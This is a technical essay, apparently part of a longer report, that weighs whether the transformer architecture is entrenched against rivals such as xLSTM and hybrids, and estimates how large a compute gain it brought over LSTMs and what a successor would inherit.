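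The strongest case for a purely recurrent design comes from Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 672 xLSTMs and Llama 2-style transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had lower loss at every level of compute they tested. It uses less compute to mix positions, which leaves more for the rest of the network, so the best xLSTM for a given amount of compute has more parameters than the best transformer. The xLSTM also produced its first token 30–50% sooner after a 16,000-token prompt.

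Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but the study has weaknesses. It measured only loss, an average that can look good even when a model fails at the few tokens that require exact recall. The training settings came from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favored the xLSTM. The transformer was a 2023 design with full attention and no mixture-of-experts layers. The largest run used 8.5 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the number used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

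### Dragon Hatchling's puzzle score

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), published by Pathway in August 2026, drew more attention. It tested a Dragon Hatchling model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The model writes the examples into its memory, then refines an internal draft of the answer over several rounds without producing any text. With only 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public puzzles within two attempts, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model, on its low-effort setting, solved 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle. After OpenAI cut its prices by 80%, Dragon Hatchling was still about 11 times cheaper.

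Dragon Hatchling's score is low. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in December 2024 that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a hidden set of similar puzzles, though at a far higher cost. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* notes that many models do much better than Dragon Hatchling. It also reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, replicated the result.

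The comparison of costs is also uneven. Pathway trained its model on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general-purpose model. Pathway counted only rented chip time, while OpenAI's price has to cover other costs too. In another of the paper's tests, the model's standard setting had the same score but cost $0.0027 per puzzle, which would reduce the advantage to a factor of three. Most importantly, the paper doesn't include a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the architecture. Engdahl and colleagues say early experiments show transformer-like scaling at up to 600 billion parameters, but they give no figures and keep the exact update rules secret.

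### Hybrids

Hybrids keep a few attention layers for exact recall and use recurrent layers for the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. According to heise online's *Alibaba's LLM Qwen3 at the next level*, the company found that this mix did better than one kind of attention in every layer. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released a month later, uses the same ratio and a similar recurrent layer. Three quarters of its layers have no growing cache, so the total cache is about 75% smaller.

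Some of the reported savings have other causes. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* describes Qwen3-Next as comparable to a 32-billion-parameter model that took more than ten times as much compute to train. But Qwen3-Next is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, which by itself accounts for about a tenfold difference. The hybrid layers matter more for long texts, where the model runs over ten times faster beyond 32,000 tokens.

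The design spread quickly. Alibaba used it in every generation from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, and Moonshot adopted a hybrid for its flagship Kimi K3. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes an August 2026 preview of Qwen4 with 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers. The attention layers are sparse, and an indexer like DeepSeek's limits each one to about 2,000 tokens, however long the text is.

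Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, considers the ratio of recurrent to attention layers more informative than the label "hybrid". By that measure, recurrence has replaced attention in most layers of these models. But developers have kept the rest of the transformer, including its feed-forward layers with experts, residual connection and training on next-token prediction. It is therefore more accurate to say that the transformer absorbed its rivals than that they replaced it. Much of what the recurrent designs had to offer, mainly processing long texts with less computation, is already part of the current trend.

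### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax moved the other way, from a hybrid with linear attention in MiniMax-Text-01 to full attention in every layer of M2, released in October 2025. Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining, explained the reversal in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where one answer is needed to ask the next question, such as identifying Anna's manager before finding that person's office. The team built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not rule out other weaknesses at still larger scale.

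*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to chain two lookups, a block with one attention layer needs a memory that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size, no matter how many recurrent layers surround it. Letting the attention layer search its cache several times in a row removes this limit for chains of two lookups. Working hybrids contain many such blocks, so the proof does not show that they must fail, but it points to the same weakness MiniMax found.

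MiniMax also tried hybrids in which most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that every variant did worse on retrieval and multi-hop reasoning, even after further training on up to trillions of tokens. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, layers with a 128-token window beat full attention on hard reasoning tests, provided that each attention head had an extra learned score that let it put weight on no token at all. The results may differ because MiniMax built its hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention. Sun suspected that the heads responsible for retrieval form early in training and barely change afterward.

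The episode shows how weak the evidence from small tests can be, but it did not settle the question of efficient attention. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), written by a member of a team that builds hybrids, argued at the time that MiniMax had not declared efficient attention dead. Sun had expected its benefits to grow as texts got longer. Seven months later, MiniMax presented sparse attention for its next model, M3, with a claimed 15.6-fold speedup in text generation at one million tokens, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026).

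### How the transformer could be entrenched

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better. Neural networks went decades without suitable chips. Today's graphics processors suit the transformer, and chipmakers design new generations for the models that customers already run.

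Some designs are at a disadvantage because they use current chips inefficiently. *The Hardware Friction Map*, an essay on how architectures spread, estimates that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for every connection, use only about 10% of a chip's capacity for matrix multiplication. In a test by Waleffe and colleagues, the original Mamba took almost three times as long to train as Mamba-2.

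Hardware is a less convincing explanation for why the newer recurrent designs haven't displaced the transformer. The essay argues that training pure state-space models becomes prohibitively expensive above about 13 billion parameters, and *What Actually Works*, by the same writer, found no public one above 7 billion in late 2025. But Waleffe and colleagues trained their hybrid on 1,024 chips at 29.9% of peak speed, almost the same as the transformer's 30.7%. Developers may have skipped large pure models because hybrids scored better. The hardware lottery probably matters more for ideas that were never seriously tested.

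The transformer has also been tuned more than its rivals. Engineers have spent nine years finding step sizes, starting values and data mixtures that suit it, and a new design usually has to borrow them. Tay and colleagues used one set of training settings, taken from a transformer, for all ten architectures. Sun notes that architectures respond differently to data and optimizers, so repeating an experiment from last month with today's data could reverse its conclusion.

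Fair tests at large scale would settle such doubts, but they take a lot of compute. The 672 runs in the xLSTM study took 3.2 × 10²³ operations in total, about 3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. Few academic groups have access to even that much compute, and MiniMax's experience suggests that it may not be enough. Some problems appear only after pretraining. MiniMax did not discover that its linear attention was sensitive to rounding errors until it began reinforcement learning.

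A new design also needs software to serve it to users. Chat services save the cache of a shared opening, such as a long instruction, and reuse it for later requests. A transformer's cache can be cut off after any token, but a recurrent network's memory is a single running summary, so the software must save copies of it at the right points. The same difficulty affects speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. After a rejection, a transformer only has to delete the last cache entries, while a recurrent network has to restore an earlier memory.

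These problems were temporary. When Qwen3-Next came out, vLLM (2025), a widely used serving program, still listed automatic prefix caching for hybrids, which reuses saved computation for prompt openings, as future work. Eleven months later, LMSYS's rival program SGLang supported both prefix caching and speculative decoding for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on release day.

Llion Jones, who co-authored the 2017 paper and later co-founded a company to look for alternatives, blames the transformer's success. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him as saying that the field is in a "local minimum" and that the models work so well that it is "too easy for people to sweep these problems under the carpet". In this view, researchers can count on small gains from improving a transformer, while a new design will probably start out worse and may never catch up, so the field as a whole explores too little even though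 each researcher chooses sensibly. The same essay quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that scaling has left "more companies than ideas".

### Why laboratories would still adopt something better

AI companies have a strong incentive to replace a worse design. Compute is one of their largest costs, and an architecture that needed half as much would let them train a better model or charge less than their competitors. They have also been willing to make difficult changes. According to *The Hardware Friction Map*, mixtures of experts took about three years to become standard, and DeepSeek had to rewrite the scheduling software for its whole cluster to train V3. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute ordinary attention, took about 20 months to spread. Less than a year after Qwen3-Next, hybrids had become the standard Qwen design and Moonshot had adopted one for its flagship model.

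Given this record, entrenchment is unlikely to have kept out a better architecture that developers had already tested at scale. Software and habit can delay a useful design by one to three years, but they can't explain nine years of dominance. The better explanation is that purely recurrent networks were worse at recall, and that companies adopted recurrent layers once hybrids with attention had solved that problem. The 2017 transformer was not the best possible design, but no known alternative has been enough of an improvement for companies to abandon attention altogether.

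The reply is weaker for designs that nobody has built or scaled. Incentives lead companies to pursue options they recognize, and they may never recognize a design that needs different chips or performs badly below a billion parameters. Each company also has a reason to let another pay for the first large test, since a published success is easy to copy. A much better architecture could therefore exist without any laboratory having knowingly passed it up, although the known rivals are not evidence that one does.

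## How large the gain from recurrent networks to transformers was

The move from recurrent networks to transformers is the most recent time a new architecture took over language modeling, so it is the main precedent for what a successor might do. The gain was modest in 2017, when the transformer beat the best recurrent translation systems with roughly a fifth to a tenth of the training compute. The transformer's advantage seems to grow with compute, so estimates of the compute savings for the much larger models that followed reach factors in the hundreds. But those estimates extrapolate from very small experiments and depend heavily on which recurrent network is used for comparison.

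### From attention to GPT-3

In 2014 a team at Google built Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system with the single-vector bottleneck. The same year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio got around the bottleneck by adding attention to a recurrent translation model. Attention, the transformer's central operation, was therefore in use three years before the transformer. GNMT, which Google Translate adopted in 2016, combined deep stacks of LSTMs with attention.

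By 2016 researchers were also using self-attention, in which positions in a text attend to other positions in the same text. Most still combined it with a recurrent network, but Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google built a small model without recurrence to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the three, then proposed replacing recurrent networks entirely with self-attention, and that proposal became the 2017 paper.

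Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The scores below use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| System | German score | French score | Compute, German | Compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTMs with attention) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTMs with a mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
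| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The larger transformer had the best score on both tasks. For French, it used about a fifth as much compute as the best LSTM system. The smaller transformer trained for 12 hours on eight chips and beat every earlier system on German, but scored below all of them on French.

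These operation counts are estimated from chip time. Eight chips running for 3.5 days at 9.5 trillion operations per second each give 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This method overcounts operations for a network that left its chips partly idle, so some of the transformer's advantage may come from keeping the chips busier.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much less compute a newer system needs to match an older system's score. On the French task, the transformer needed 9 times less compute than GNMT, which was a year older, and 61 times less than the 2014 Seq2Seq system. The difference suggests that recurrent translation systems had already improved a great deal between 2014 and 2016.

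Researchers next pretrained transformers on ordinary text and then adapted them to particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters and learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 books. Google's BERT followed in October with up to 340 million parameters, and learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Pretraining also worked without transformers, as ELMo, which was built from LSTMs, had set records with it earlier that year.

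OpenAI then mostly made its models larger. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula, about 14,000 times as many as training the larger transformer of 2017.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how much of the improvement between language models came from scale and how much from better algorithms. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed about 79% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer to scale and 21% to better algorithms. From that transformer to GPT-3, they attributed 93% to scale.

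This division may understate the architecture's contribution. If the transformer also made it practical to use 14,000 times as much compute, some of the improvement from scale is also due to the architecture. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility. An LSTM has to process each text in order, so a team in 2020 would have had trouble using thousands of chips efficiently to train one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

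The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match its performance. If the new method reaches a given loss with 100 units of compute and the old one needs 300, the gain is 3.

A gain can be constant or scale-dependent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, points out that one test at any size is enough to measure a constant gain, but measuring how a scale-dependent gain grows requires tests at several sizes.

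A scale-dependent gain arises when the new design has a better exponent in its scaling law. Suppose the old design's reducible loss falls as C^(−α) and the new design's as C^(−β), with β larger than α, and that the two curves cross at a compute level C₀. If the new design uses compute C, the old design matches it with an amount C′ for which

(C′/C₀)^α = (C/C₀)^β

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

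f(C) = C′/C = (C/C₀)^(β/α − 1)

With β/α = 1.2 and C₀ = 10¹⁶ operations, the formula gives these values:

| Compute of the new design | Compute the old design needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 |
| 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ | 16 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 100 |

With an exponent only 20% larger, the new design is 100 times more efficient than the old one at 10²⁶ operations, about the scale of the largest recent training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its relative efficiency by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Below 10¹⁶ operations, the new design is less efficient than the old one.

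The result also depends on whether C is the compute of the new design, as in the table, or of the old one. If an old-design run used 10²² operations, the new design would match it with only 10 times less compute, because the two would be compared at a lower level of performance.

The formula assumes that both designs have the same irreducible loss, which is reasonable because that loss should depend on the text and not on the network. It also assumes that both exponents hold over the whole range, which is much less certain when the range covers many powers of ten.

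### LSTMs in longer texts and in speech

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, in passages of 1,024 tokens. Near the start of a passage, LSTMs predicted tokens as well as transformers with the same number of parameters. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens, as one would expect of networks with a small fixed-size memory. The transformers' predictions kept improving through the whole passage.

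This comparison held the number of parameters equal, not the compute, so it does not give a compute-equivalent gain. It shows that the gain is larger on longer texts, so a test on short passages would miss much of the transformer's advantage.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, made the first clear measurement of different exponents for LSTMs and transformers, using 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes. Their networks received 100 vectors of sound data per second and predicted the next ten. As compute grew, the reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving it took 64 times as much compute for the LSTM and 34 times as much for the transformer.

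The ratio of those exponents is 1.18, close to the 1.2 in the example. The two designs also approached the same irreducible loss, which supports the assumption that this loss is a property of the data. The LSTM was better at small sizes. Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to become more efficient as models grew, so much of its advantage in speech was still a prediction four years after its introduction.

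### Seven times or sixty times

Ho and colleagues used published results to estimate the gain. They collected the scores of 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent, on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law to these scores in which algorithms improve at a steady rate every year and transformers get an extra reduction in loss.

That extra reduction was 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute in the fit that an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to make up for it (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). By the same method, algorithms as a whole improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, so the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

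The figure of about 60 sometimes attributed to the same paper is Hernandez and Brown's 61, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example shortly before giving their own estimate. Its baseline is a 2014 translation system without attention, so it includes three years of other improvements. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the transformer from such improvements, so their 7 is the better estimate of what it added to existing methods. Their estimate is also close to the factor of 9 over GNMT.

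But their method could hardly have found a gain that grows with scale, because it assumed that being a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion at every size. The estimate therefore barely changes with compute, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried models with changing exponents, which predicted held-out results about as well. Published scores were too noisy to show which description was right. The analysis did not control for text length, so it may understate the advantage on long texts.

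### Gundlach and colleagues' experiments

The most detailed study is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026). They set out to find which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

The researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and removed its improvements one at a time. Normalizing before each layer instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain, the Adam optimizer 1.67-fold, rotary position encoding 1.44-fold and SwiGLU 1.17-fold. Changes to the step-size schedule made less than a 5% difference.

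Together, the improvements saved less compute than one would expect from these numbers. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by undoing four changes at once: the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate effects predicted that it would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare testing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T.

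In these small networks, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including published estimates of the gains from mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76 times. The 22,000-fold figure is about 290 times as large as that.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing factor came from gains that grow with scale, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same web text with the same tokenizer. For each design, the team tried eight step sizes at each of 11 network widths and fitted a rule for the best one. The reducible loss then fell with these exponents:

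| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Nearly all of the difference came from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, and the later improvements barely changed the exponent. The ratio of the first two exponents is 1.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's gain. The gain rose more slowly in the speech experiments, where a tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about 1.5.

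In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 times at about 10¹⁵ operations to 29 times at about 10¹⁷. Extrapolating the fitted curves beyond that range gives a gain of about 77 times at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, and 352 times at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² operations. By that extrapolation, an LSTM would have needed about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations to match a transformer trained at the 2023 level.

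Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement at 2023 compute. This is the product of three factors: 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 for inventions with a constant gain, mostly mixtures of experts. Because they multiply, their shares of the improvement depend on their logarithms. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, so on this measure the transformer accounts for 72% of the improvement.

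That share refers only to the progress they could explain. A factor of 352 would be 59% of the full 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer accounted for about 20% of the same total. The two estimates differ mainly because one study assumed a nearly constant gain and the other extrapolated a growing one.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions

The factor of 3.7 comes from a correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the correction in 2022, and the corrected proportions are named after Chinchilla, a model the team trained using them. Later studies traced the error to Kaplan's team running small experiments, leaving the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts, and using the same warm-up period for every model.

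The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use show the effect for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| | Kaplan proportions | Chinchilla proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 6 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.22 | 2.12 |

A developer using Chinchilla proportions could reach the loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The two recommendations perform almost equally well at 10¹⁹ operations, but at 10²³ the formula gives a gain of about 7 times. Ho and colleagues calculated a similar gain, 2 to 4 times, for the leading models of their time.

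So a gain can grow with scale without any change in architecture. The historical size of this gain is uncertain, because it isn't clear how many developers had followed Kaplan's recommendation. The gain also affects the transformer's figure, because the 352 is for a transformer with Kaplan proportions. A 2017-style transformer with Chinchilla proportions would be about 1,300 times as efficient as the LSTM at the same compute, because the two factors multiply. How much of the 1,300 to attribute to the architecture depends partly on how one chooses to count.

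### How reliable the larger estimates are

The 2023 estimate extrapolates to about 100,000 times more compute than the largest experiments used, so small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total improvement ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they held the coefficient of the curve fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million times, although that method also changes the losses in the range they had measured. The transformer and the Chinchilla proportions together still made up most of the explained progress in these tests, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular multiplier.

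The models also differed from useful language models in how their parameters were distributed. The largest LSTM had a width of 384 and a vocabulary table with an entry for each of 50,257 tokens. That table contained 19.3 million of the network's 20.5 million parameters, leaving 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The table contained a little under half of the parameters in the largest transformer tested, and it contains less than 1% in GPT-3. It is hard to know whether a trend measured in such networks continues in models where the layers between input and output contain most of the parameters.

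A single LSTM layer was a sensible choice at this size. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every scale. But Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, so a much larger LSTM should have many layers. A curve fitted only to one-layer networks may therefore underestimate how well large LSTMs could have performed.

The LSTMs may also have had worse training settings, since Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling them. They tuned the step size equally carefully for every design, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets. One of these settings let error signals pass back through only 32 tokens. They acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the exponents. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent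 was much worse than the Adam optimizer for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

Two other features of the experiments probably make the transformer's gain look too small. First, the texts were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs did not level off until about the hundredth token, so the experiments captured little of the transformer's advantage on long texts. Second, compute-equivalent gain measures the number of operations but not how long they take. An LSTM's steps have to run one after another, so an LSTM with enough compute to match a large transformer might have taken impractically long to train.

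The translation results of 2017 provide a rough check on the extrapolation. At about 10¹⁹ operations, the transformer was 6 to 9 times as efficient as GNMT, while the fitted curves give a factor of about 77 for that year. The comparison isn't exact, since translation scores are not the same as pretraining loss. More importantly, GNMT had many layers and used attention, while the LSTM used as the baseline in the experiments had one layer and no attention. Some of the gain attributed to the transformer in the experiments had therefore probably reached working systems before 2017, through attention and deeper networks.

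The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but without any new invention. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% per year compared with LSTMs, but it does not improve compared with ordinary transformers, because the gain from experts stays at a factor of 2.

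The factor of 2 is uncertain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains from mixtures of experts. One found a gain of 7 times at 10²² operations and the other found 20 times at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with compute. If the studies are right, the transformer's share of the total is smaller than 72%.

The transformer might show no gain over a recent recurrent network such as the xLSTM, which reached a lower loss with the same compute. When Beck and colleagues gave each design its best proportions, the two needed about the same number of parameters to reach a given loss and trained on similar amounts of data. The xLSTM dates from 2024 and borrows much from the transformer, so it doesn't change how large the gain was in 2017. But it suggests that the old LSTM's poor exponent was a weakness of that design, which later recurrent networks could fix.

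The transformer's initial gain over recurrent networks was roughly 5 to 10 times, according to translation results, a statistical analysis of 230 language models and experiments with small networks. Weaker evidence from both speech and text suggests that the gain later grew. A reasonable estimate for the models of 2023 is between 10 and 1,000 times, depending on the baseline.

If the gain did grow with compute, its initial size depended on when the transformer was invented. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that a transformer first introduced in 2023 would have brought a gain of 352 instead of 77, because developers had more compute by then. Forethought argues more generally that a scale-dependent method is worth more the later someone finds it. A late successor could in principle start with a larger advantage than the transformer had, though forecasters disagree about whether this precedent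 makes a sudden jump likely.

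## What a new architecture would inherit from the transformer era

A successor to the transformer would enter a field with millions of AI chips, trillions of tokens of cleaned text and nine years of experience in training large networks. Most of this does not depend on the transformer, so a successor could use it from the start. Software and settings designed for attention would be less useful, and a design that differed more from the transformer would inherit less.

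### The overhang argument

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives a short version of the argument. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is replying to people who think that human-level AI needs a "new paradigm" and is therefore far away. One reason to expect a long wait is that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that most of that time went on scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

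1. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on building larger models.
2. Laboratories now have the chips, data and skills that took those years to build up.
3. A new architecture could use them.
4. At least one leading laboratory would be willing to bet on the new architecture.
5. Therefore a new architecture would reach its full effect much sooner after its invention than the transformer did.

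The history mostly fits this argument. Training compute grew about 14,000-fold between the larger transformer of 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020. But GPT-3 came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and in between OpenAI worked out how to use human ratings to turn a text predictor into a helpful chatbot. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries includes that method, under 2022. The need for this method hardly weakens the conclusion, because a new architecture could use it too.

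Alexander predicts a short delay, however, rather than a jump. In this account, laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stalls, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress will then continue from the same point at the same rate. A jump would also require the new design to be far more efficient than today's transformer at today's scale. An overhang can't create that advantage, but it could let developers use all of it quickly.

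### Chips and data centers

The research group Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running, if installation takes three months. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier. Scaling is still under way. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

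OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have delivered roughly 6.8 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, assuming 400 trillion per H100-equivalent, about two fifths of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. At that rate, they could repeat the training of the larger 2017 transformer in a thirtieth of a second, GPT-3 in just under 8 minutes and Llama 3.1 405B in 15 hours. No single training run could use so many chips so efficiently, but a new architecture would not have to wait years for enough compute.

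These chips are already in use, though. OpenAI's total covers research, training and serving customers. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data center and part of another. To train a new architecture at full scale, a laboratory would have to take chips from work that already earns money or from its next transformer.

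Few people would have to agree before a new architecture could use much of the world's existing AI compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Developers could also rent more, because the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the total.

Most of these chips would suit any design built mainly on large matrix multiplications. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes them as processors for massive parallel arithmetic, and attention is only one use of such arithmetic. But some of their speed comes from using less precise numbers. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. A design that needed 16 bits would get only about half the speed that the count of H100-equivalents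 implies. A new design could well need that precision, since MiniMax found that its linear attention was sensitive to rounding errors.

A design that needed entirely different chips would inherit much less. The wait for those chips might be short, because developers replace their chips often. For leading AI chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. But the hardware lottery would still apply, because chipmakers would need a reason to design for an architecture that no one had yet tested at scale.

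### What older image networks gained from newer methods

The clearest evidence on training recipes comes from computer vision, where researchers trained an old architecture with transformer-era methods. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that the model needed 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015. Researchers soon adopted new training methods for vision transformers, so it was unclear how much of their lead was due to the architecture.

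*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the architecture of ResNet-50 fixed and changed only its training. The new recipe used a newer optimizer, went through the data 600 times instead of 90, and altered the training images more heavily, for example by blending two photographs into one. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. Some of this gain came from the additional compute, but a recipe with 100 passes, on smaller images, still reached 78.1%.

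In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) also changed the network. They started from ResNet-50 and copied the design choices of Swin-T, a vision transformer, one by one, except for attention. They called the result ConvNeXt.

| Step | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its old recipe | 76.1% |
| Training recipe close to that of vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Swin-T's division of blocks between stages | 79.4% |
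| Cutting the image into small patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, with larger filters | 80.6% |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers, of the transformer's type | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image, with added normalization | 82.0% |
| *Swin-T, for comparison* | *81.3%* |

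ConvNeXt has no attention and needs about as much computation as Swin-T. The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and the design choices account for the rest. Each of those choices had already been tried in convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them. Some worked only in combination. For example, the transformer's type of normalization did worse than the usual type in the original ResNet, but slightly better once the other changes were in place.

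These were small models, and researchers still expected vision transformers to outperform convolutional networks at scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) by pretraining NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labeled images. The largest reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Two vision transformers that reached 90.2% and 90.3% would have taken an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core hours. Without the additional images, the best NFNet had reached only 86.8%. Convolutional networks had therefore benefited from large-scale data and compute about as much as vision transformers.

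The parallel has limits. Convolutional networks had decades of engineering behind them, while a successor to the transformer would start with almost none. Classifying photographs is also a much narrower task than modeling language. The NFNets were optimized for one kind of chip and ran less well on others, so even this tie depended partly on hardware.

### How much of a recipe transfers

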